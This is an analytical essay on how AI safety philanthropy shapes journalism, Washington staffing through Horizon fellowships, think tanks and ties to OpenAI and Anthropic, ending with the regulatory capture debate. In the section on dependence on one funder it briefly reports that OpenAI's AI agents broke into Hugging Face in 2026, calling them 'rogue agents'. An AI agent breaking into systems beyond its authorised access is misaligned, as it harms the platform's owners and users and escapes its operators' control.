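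Critics think the donors are buying favourable coverage of their cause. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. One fellow, at NBC News, reported on accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. NBC disclosed the connection. In September 2026 the Examiner published Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, which extended the charge to other organisations.

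Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied to the Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms have "complete autonomy" from Tarbell, and that Tarbell is independent of its donors. Tarbell says it chooses applicants for their journalism and their understanding of AI, without regard to ideology. Its publication, Transformer, states in *Editorial standards and ethics* that it is editorially independent of its funders.

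The Examiner's review is weak evidence of slanted coverage. Its list of worrying subjects includes deepfakes, biased models, cheating and the energy used by data centres, which many reporters unconnected to Tarbell also cover. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would have been more informative. But Crosson's assurance does not fully address Shazeda Ahmed's concern that some fellows arrive already sharing the community's assumptions. A donor can also change what newspapers cover simply by paying for more reporters on one subject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to AI safety, doubted that more AI reporters were needed, since he already had more AI reporting than he could use.

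AI companies pay for journalism too. OpenAI has added $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* accuses Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction. The Center offers journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate the present effects of AI.

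### Grants and lobbying budgets

Coefficient Giving's $168 million for AI in 2024 was far more than any AI company spent lobbying the US government that year. According to their disclosures to Congress, Meta spent about $24 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's figure covers all its lobbying, including on subjects such as privacy and tax.

But the two kinds of spending paid for different things. Most of the grants went to researchers, computing and training. American law forbids private foundations to earmark grants for lobbying, although rich donors can pay for it in other ways. The companies' disclosures leave out advertising, state lobbying and donations to think tanks. A lobbyist can achieve a lot with a small budget. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes months of conversations that IBM and its allies had with Jay Obernolte, the Republican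 who chaired a House task force on AI. Obernolte called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues were questioning the danger.

Opponents of regulation have published much larger totals. A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted $5.9 billion spent by a network of donors around Coefficient Giving and another $37.8 billion pledged. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's article about the report deceptive. The $5.9 billion is close to the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has spent on all its causes, including malaria and farm animals. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites a tally that puts the funder's AI safety spending at about $336 million by 2024, or 12% of its giving.

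### Dependence on one funder

When one organisation pays for most of a field, a change in its priorities can leave others short of money. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, withdrew from several areas, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, lost its main source of grants and had to appeal to the site's readers for donations. Researchers who have seen this happen may well choose projects they expect the funder to like and hesitate to criticise it. Coefficient Giving also encourages some grantees to expand and helps to start organisations it thinks should exist, so its views affect which questions researchers study.

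Berger acknowledges part of this danger in his letter, warning his staff against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. He thinks the marginalist approach helps, because a good proposal can win funding even if it does not fit the funder's strategy. This gives applicants some protection, though the funder still decides what counts as good.

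Berger also argues that philanthropy should support causes that neither voters nor markets will pay for, and that governments move too slowly to do this work alone. His example is Redwood Research, which he says would not exist without philanthropic support. In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then brought in Redwood and METR, another non-profit, to investigate. Berger expects some of the people trained at such organizations to work for regulators later.

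TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes a different weakness in the arrangement. The next wave of donations will come largely from shares in AI companies, so a fall in their value would cut the budget for outside scrutiny. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are already heavily exposed to AI investments. A commenter on Chen's draft replied that a crash might not matter much, since safety funding would be less valuable then. That is plausible if share prices fall because the technology has stalled, but if they fall because competition has wiped out the profits, the systems will be just as capable and the auditors will have less money.

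Funders have mainly responded to the criticism that funding is too concentrated by bringing in more donors. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had always meant Coefficient Giving's research and recommendations to be available to others. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from other donors, over twice as much as the year before, and its team for working with them grew from two people to ten. This money makes the field less dependent on one fortune, but these donors rely on the same staff to choose the grants, so an applicant those staff have turned down gains little from it.

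## How fellowships and think tanks place people in Washington

Members of Congress and federal agencies often take on staff paid by outside organisations. Scientific societies have supplied such staff for decades. Since 2022 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit that began as an Open Philanthropy programme, has also supplied specialists in AI and biotechnology. Think tanks employ people who later join the government, and sometimes lend it staff directly.

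### How Horizon chooses and places its fellows

Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship to effective altruists in 2021. Its announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, said the program aimed to enlarge the community of people who worked on both US policy and the funder's "longtermism-motivated" causes, especially AI and biosecurity. Applicants needed an aptitude for policy work, some knowledge of technology, and "sufficient alignment" with Open Philanthropy's longtermist interests and priorities.

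Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the project. He had worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then helped start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls that CSET found it risky to hire people who understood the technology but had no policy experience, and that few programmes existed to train them. After one round of fellowships, he co-founded Horizon as a separate organisation, with grants from Open Philanthropy to launch it.

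The next class of Horizon fellows starts work in summer 2027. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test. Horizon trains successful applicants part-time from January to March, mostly online, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

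In April and May the fellows look for a host, which can be a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. They decide whom to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most receive several offers. The host directs and supervises their work, and Horizon pays them. Junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, earn $78,000 a year, fellows earn $130,000, and senior fellows earn at least $190,000. Placements last six months for junior fellows and a year for the others, and a second term is possible. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary.

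Horizon's first class, in 2022, had 15 fellows. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Horizon chose 27 fellows for 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), and 35 for 2026. It has placed more than 80 people since 2022, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January. If that includes everyone in the 2025 class, about 40 started in 2023 and 2024 combined. The advertisement also gives a total of more than 100, which probably includes the incoming class.

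Horizon also runs a part-time Career Accelerator, which began in 2025 and gives people advice and grants of up to $100,000 to help them move into AI policy. The first two groups had more than 60 participants. Another Horizon programme places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

Horizon says over 90% of its fellowship's alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Pentagon. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an earlier evaluation for donors, found that everyone who had finished a fellowship was still in policy or public service. The fellows the evaluators interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, but the evaluators thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. As with graduates of the AI safety courses, some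 fellows would probably have found such jobs anyway.

### The law on outside-paid staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, non-profits and other levels of government. The original employer can continue to pay them, whether or not the agency reimburses it. Horizon pays its fellows' salaries without reimbursement, but when the White House borrowed the political scientist Ben Buchanan from Georgetown in 2021, the university paid him and the government reimbursed the university every month. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes Buchanan's arrangement from official records.

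Press accounts usually cite the same Act as the legal basis for Horizon's placements in Congress. But Congress wrote the Act mainly for agencies, and the House and Senate have their own ethics rules for fellows paid by outside sources.

A placement can be legal and still involve a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. In the Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, he describes the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description is inaccurate for most fellows, since Horizon says it takes no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a donor directory. Stretton's objection applies better to Horizon's main donor, Dustin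 Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic.

### Politico's investigation and the replies

In October 2023 Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon into Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the investigation for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

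Some fellows worked for the senators with the most influence over AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was running an inquiry into how Congress should regulate AI. His three main allies, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees involved in writing AI rules.

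Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of its entire first class of fellows, so voters could have found them, though few would have known to look. Lazzaro still described the foundation as "covertly wielding influence". The published list included Max Katz, a physicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia and was joining Heinrich's office to support its work on technology and energy.

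Politico also linked the fellows to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. It reported critics' fears that this focus would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain technology companies. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* recounts that the AI researcher Deborah Raji objected to licensing in particular, arguing that only a few companies could comply and that it would entrench existing monopolies. The list of placements does not show that any fellow had proposed licensing.

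Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon. He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows directly. He also denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. His denial fits the later arrangement better than the original one. The 2021 announcement had asked applicants to share the foundation's priorities, and the terms for the 2023 class, set out in Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, required the foundation's agreement to renew a placement.

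Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had been "hands-off" from the beginning. He said Horizon took no policy positions and would refuse money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. He also said people who have worked for AI companies can be quite critical of them.

Zwetsloot had always planned for Open Philanthropy to be one of several funders. But in 2023, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million, while the other donors listed for that year in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gave a total of $140,000. Like much of the AI safety field, Horizon depended heavily on one fortune.

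### Republican offices and conservative partners

By the time of the Examiner's 2025 article, Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Others had gone to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The article focused on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentioned work "supporting export controls". Another fellow had researched the subject at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers the controls. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign customers for the best chips. His office did not answer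 when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

Horizon replied that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their hosts decide what they work on. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and export controls. Some had also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

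Horizon has since begun to recruit jointly with the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre technology think tank. In August 2026 they held a three-day workshop in Washington for people considering careers in AI policy, where participants could meet officials from the Trump administration and Congress (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*, 2026). Many participants in earlier workshops went on to fellowships at Horizon or FAI, according to Harvard's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). FAI also runs its own eight-week course, with 20 places, on what a conservative vision for AI policy would look like (Foundation for American Innovation, *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*).

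Horizon also has ties to less partisan institutions. It has run events with Brown University's Pandemic Center and a centre at Texas A&M's Bush School. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The last two run their own congressional fellowships. Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, names Michael Kratsios as a Horizon board member. Kratsios was chief technology officer in Trump's first administration and became Trump's science adviser in 2025.

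Horizon has a practical reason to work with conservatives, because a Republican office that sees it as a front for effective altruism will not take its fellows. These partnerships are evidence that some conservatives find Horizon useful, but joint workshops and grants do not require the partners to agree about AI.

### CSET, RAND and GovAI

The think tank CSET has influenced policy through both its research and its staff. Jason Matheny, who had led the US intelligence community's research agency, founded it in 2019. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Matheny held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. He brought in Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policies.

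Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, complained in letters to federal agencies in 2024 that large AI companies were influencing policy from the inside through fellows and borrowed staff. Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the restrictions on chip exports to China, and the Examiner pointed to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which supported the restrictions. But the administration announced the restrictions in October 2022, and the Anthropic letter that the Examiner cites is from 2025, so it is weak evidence of Buchanan's reasons. Many people who worry about China's armed forces support the same policy and have no tie to Anthropic.

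Buchanan replied that he had broken no rules and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had also used the 1970 Act to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. That seems the most likely explanation here, but a donor's money can still help some experts become prominent while others with equally good ideas go unnoticed.

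Matheny left the White House in 2022 to run RAND, which is much larger than CSET and earns most of its income from government contracts. Open Philanthropy has funded its work on AI and biosecurity. Horizon fellows have worked at RAND, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 he told colleagues that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and Biden's forthcoming executive order on AI.

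GovAI, which has also received Open Philanthropy grants, used to do most of its work from Britain. It traces its history to a group at Yale in 2016, two years before the Oxford centre was founded. In November 2026 it announced a permanent office in Washington (GovAI 2026). It has five researchers on US policy and hopes to have dozens within a few years. Their recent subjects include job losses, the economics of data centres and the obstacles to using AI in the armed forces, all of which interest officials who give little thought to human extinction.

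The Washington office also trains people. It took 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026, each for three months of full-time work. A separate part-time course teaches people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three groups have completed it and a fourth is due to finish in December. The course can reach officials without paying their salaries, so its reach would not show up in a count of government staff paid by outside groups.

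People who have worked or studied at GovAI have held posts at the National Security Council, in the Senate and at the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, according to GovAI. Others have worked at Heritage, FAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office. GovAI's list doesn't show how many people held these posts or how senior they were. It also combines alumni with current staff and affiliates, some of whom may have worked in government before joining GovAI.

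### What is ordinary about the arrangement

Congress has long relied on outside groups for staff with specialist knowledge. The American Political Science Association (APSA) has run a congressional fellowship since the 1950s, and AAAS has run one since the 1970s. APSA's *Fellowship FAQs* describes the association's fellows as doing full-time work similar to that of congressional staff. APSA's 2024–2025 class included an official from Thailand's foreign ministry, whom the Asia Foundation sponsored (Sampson 2024, *Meet the 2024-2025 Congressional Fellows*).

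Sponsors often have an interest in the subject. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, accepts only members of its parent body for its congressional fellowships, some of which are devoted to the electricity grid. Politico reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Two months after its investigation of Open Philanthropy, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were funding congressional staff who worked on AI. Any resulting law would have applied to these companies, which is a more direct conflict of interest than a philanthropist's concern about extinction.

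Horizon pays more than the older programmes. IEEE-USA's *General Information* lists a stipend of $95,000 plus $5,000 for moving. APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources* lists $66,000 for nine and a half months in 2025–2026, or about $83,000 a year.

The most unusual feature of the Open Philanthropy fellowship was its 2021 requirement that fellows share the funder's priorities. When a reader asked how the programme would differ from TechCongress and AAAS, its organisers replied in *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* that the fellows' experience would be much the same. They expected selection to differ, because they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term implications of AI and biosecurity. An engineers' association does not usually ask its fellows to accept a theory about which of the world's problems matter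 most, though it may well want them to care about engineering.

Some older programmes also have strict rules on outside loyalties. The Health Policy Fellows programme forbids its fellows to do professional work for their home institutions once their placements begin, and requires them to get permission before speaking in public or publishing. A comparable rule for fellows from AI companies would have to cover shares and offers of future jobs.

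### Presence, shared views and changed decisions

Horizon fellows have worked in the offices that write AI policy. The fellowship's organisers have published many of the placements, and nobody disputes the ones Politico reported.

There is less evidence that the fellows share a view. The 2021 selection criteria asked for agreement with longtermist priorities, which suggests that the first class would lean towards longtermism. Three of its 15 members had worked at institutes concerned with existential risk or the long-term future: Di Cooke at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, Jassi Pannu at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hadrien Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk. But two other fellows had interests closer to AI ethics. Krystal Jackson had worked on bias in AI, and Michael Yang, who had studied algorithmic fairness, joined a project on equity in government technology.

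The criteria soon became looser. For the 2023 class, Open Philanthropy asked for interest, experience or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of technology, which a critic of longtermism could have. Horizon now says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Effective altruism's opportunities board still lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, but university careers offices advertise it too. An anonymous survey of the fellows would be much better evidence of their opinions than their previous employers or their funder's beliefs.

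Evidence that fellows have changed a decision is weaker still. Fellows are well placed to do so, because members of Congress leave much of the detail to their staff. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post by a LessWrong user who works on AI safety, says that staff sometimes write bills or amendments themselves, and it recommends Horizon as one possible route into these jobs. It also criticizes people in AI safety for talking to congressional staff too little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI safety community has taken over Washington.

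Offices and fellows also choose each other, so a senator with a Horizon fellow probably already cared about AI. Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Katz arrived. Banks might well have introduced the GAIN AI Act without a fellow, since many Republicans wanted to keep advanced chips out of China.

Sponsors' own accounts of success don't settle how much difference fellows make. *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023), published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, credits the institute's technology ethics fellows with helping to develop Biden's executive order. Several organisations contributed to that order, and each could honestly claim to have helped even if the text would have been the same without its help. Zwetsloot gave a more concrete example of a Horizon success, though it had nothing to do with AI. A fellow helped to run the government's free Covid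 test and mask programme, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

Buchanan is the best-documented case of a person with these ties shaping a major decision on AI. But he was a White House official who had done years of relevant research, and his tie to Open Philanthropy was a job at a think tank it funded. His case shows that a funder can help build expertise that a government later uses, but it is poor evidence of what a fellow can do in a one-year placement.

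Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so some offices try to get a fellow and fail. Researchers could measure fellows' influence by comparing the bills, amendments and hearings of these offices with those of the offices that got a fellow, since both groups wanted help with AI.

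## Ties to AI companies and the charge of regulatory capture

The donors who paid for policy fellowships in Washington have also put money into the companies that Congress might regulate. Open Philanthropy made a large grant to OpenAI, Dustin Moskovitz helped get Anthropic started, and DeepMind's founders met an early investor through the Singularity Institute. Because of these ties, some critics think safety campaigners are helping large companies shut out competitors, while others think the campaigners have become too close to the companies to stop them.

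### OpenAI's grant, its board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Under the grant, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and oversaw safety and governance with one other director. The foundation received no shares. It hoped to gain more from the partnership than from the work it would fund. Its staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing the risks.

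The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky had close personal ties to OpenAI. He shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI had little need for the money and mainly gained the endorsement of a funder known to worry about AI.

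Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, joined the board the same year. Another director, Tasha McCauley, was a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures. On 17 November 2023, Toner and McCauley, with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless he came back. They also had money at stake in a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

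Many commentators blamed effective altruism for the dismissal, although neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo was known as an effective altruist and Sutskever compiled much of the case against Altman. He later testified that he had been considering the dismissal for at least a year. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures and had not told it in advance about the release of ChatGPT. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board found that a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety, had prompted the decision. The directors had also discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis, which did not ease suspicions about their motives.

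Open Philanthropy had paid for a say in how OpenAI was run, but the events of 2023 suggest that this gives a funder little influence once the staff and the main investor disagree with the board. Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson in The Economist in 2024, arguing that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them.

### Anthropic's founders, investors and staff

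Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, although some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, so those early staff are a small minority.

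Much of Anthropic's early money came from the same circles. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested and attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX later put in about $500 million. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, FTX's estate sold that holding, roughly 8% of the company, to institutional buyers in 2024. The largest outside investors now include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. These companies are not thought to have invested out of concern for the long-term future.

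People have also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky went to work at Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, followed that November to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

Daniela Amodei, who like her brother does not identify with effective altruism, told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on it and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Critics on the movement's forum found this hard to believe because she is married to Karnofsky. Dario Amodei was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge. James Pollard of the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Dario's co-founder Jared Kaplan recalled a car journey the two spent as doctoral students discussing how to investigate which charities did the most good. The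 founders evidently share some of the movement's ideas. It is unclear from their statements whether they avoided the name because they disagree with the rest or because it is bad for business.

### Google DeepMind's early contacts

DeepMind's ties are older and weaker. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, had won a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch for his doctoral work on machine superintelligence. In August 2010 he and Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's annual conference in San Francisco. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, then one of the institute's main donors, and Thiel's venture capital fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Tallinn also invested.

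Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and has funded it since. Legg's concern about AI did not depend on the institute's money, and he remained concerned. In 2011 he told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

### Who gains from Anthropic's flotation

In November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Each of its seven founders holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. A founder who gives away the promised 80% will still have about $4 billion.

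*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms on which shares may go to charity. The table converts the amounts to the offer price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | 5% of the company's shares, held by a subsidiary; no timetable for spending |
| Employees' pledges | about $20 billion | many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
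| Anthropic's match of those pledges | about $46 billion | three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, one for one for newer staff |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | voluntary and revocable; the founders cannot sell some of their shares for up to a year |

Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares and still control the company. A special share gives them 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and each founder keeps a part in that control as long as he or she holds at least 2% of his or her original shares (Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of the board. But the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.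 Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes the law professor Ann Lipton as saying that people must choose whether to trust the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance society's interests.

Before the flotation, safety researchers' Anthropic shares were valuable but hard to sell. The shares now have a daily market price, which a law that slowed AI development would probably lower. Charities would lose money too. If the shares fell by 10%, the founders' pledges alone would shrink by $11 billion, roughly eleven times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year. A safety group that hopes for some of this money therefore has a financial reason to want Anthropic to prosper, even if none of its staff own shares.

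Giving shares away does not remove this kind of conflict. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). But the non-profit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Their spokesman would not name it, so outsiders can't check who benefits. Still, on the day of the flotation Moskovitz said that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing", which investors promoting a share would not usually say.

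Policy groups could receive a good deal of the money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The shares could still fund research, training and fellowships, which American law does not normally count as lobbying. Employees and founders choose their own recipients, and RAND, the Horizon Institute and many AI safety groups are charities that can accept gifts of shares. Horizon's rule against corporate money would not obviously cover a gift from an Anthropic employee, but it arguably would cover the company's matching gift. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year directly to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so the company can pay for advocacy without using the fund.

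### The capture argument

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Applied to AI safety, the argument has three steps:

1. Leading AI companies ask governments to license advanced models, or to impose similar safety rules.
2. The cost of complying is much the same for a large firm as for a small one, so it is a heavier burden on the small one.
3. Small firms give up or never start, and the leading companies keep the market.

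The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds campaigners to the charge, using an analogy from the economist Bruce Yandle. American Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly welcomed the same law because it removed their competition. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists, who may be entirely sincere, and AI companies to the bootleggers, because they profit from the rules the advocates support.

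The evidence for the first step is good, at least in 2023. In May of that year, Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license models above a certain level of capability. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GovAI, discussed licensing as one option. It refers to the licences that American agencies already require for airports, banks and power plants. It also refers to a book on how to prevent regulatory capture, so its authors knew of the danger.

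Simple arithmetic supports the second step. Suppose a licence costs $10 million. That is 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that took in $20 million over the same months. The effect also depends on how a firm releases its models. A rule requiring developers to be able to shut a model down is easy to meet for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but hard for one that publishes its model for anyone to download.

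Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law, for example, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Start-ups below that line face little or no compliance cost, and the burden falls on the companies that critics said the law would entrench.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf considers the danger more generally in a 2025 paper, *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*. According to the summary in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he identifies three features that make AI especially prone to capture. The technology changes fast, so officials must keep revising the rules. Companies know much more about their models than officials do, so officials have to ask them for advice. And a few companies hold most of the resources. Metcalf's reasoning explains why AI companies are likely to get the policy they want, but that could be strict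 licences, lax ones or no rules at all, so one has to look at what they asked for to find out which.

### What the companies supported and opposed

The table covers a few of the best-known cases.

| Company | Backed | Opposed or tried to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | California's 2025 law on advanced AI; the EU's 2025 code of practice | asked for a weaker version of California's 2024 safety bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs; drafted a federal bill in 2026 that would have overridden state laws |
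| OpenAI | licensing, in 2023; the EU code | lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose AI as high-risk in the EU's AI Act; opposed the 2024 California bill |
| Google | the EU code | opposed the 2024 California bill |
| Meta | | opposed the 2024 California bill; refused to sign the EU code |

Google and Meta opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, which they should have welcomed if safety rules entrenched the largest companies. OpenAI also opposed it, after asking for something stricter the year before. A company loses nothing by praising regulation in general terms when no bill is close to passing, and that explains OpenAI's conduct better than a plan to shut out competitors by law does. No American law has yet required a licence to develop an advanced model.

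Anthropic is a harder case. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The California law that it endorsed that year mostly required things it already did, such as publishing a safety framework, so it had to change little. It also favours restrictions on chip exports, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Its draft bill leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described the draft as stronger in some ways than a bill then before Congress and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. All of this is consistent with self-interest. But so far Anthropic has mostly backed rules that bind itself and other large developers, which would do little to keep out start-ups.

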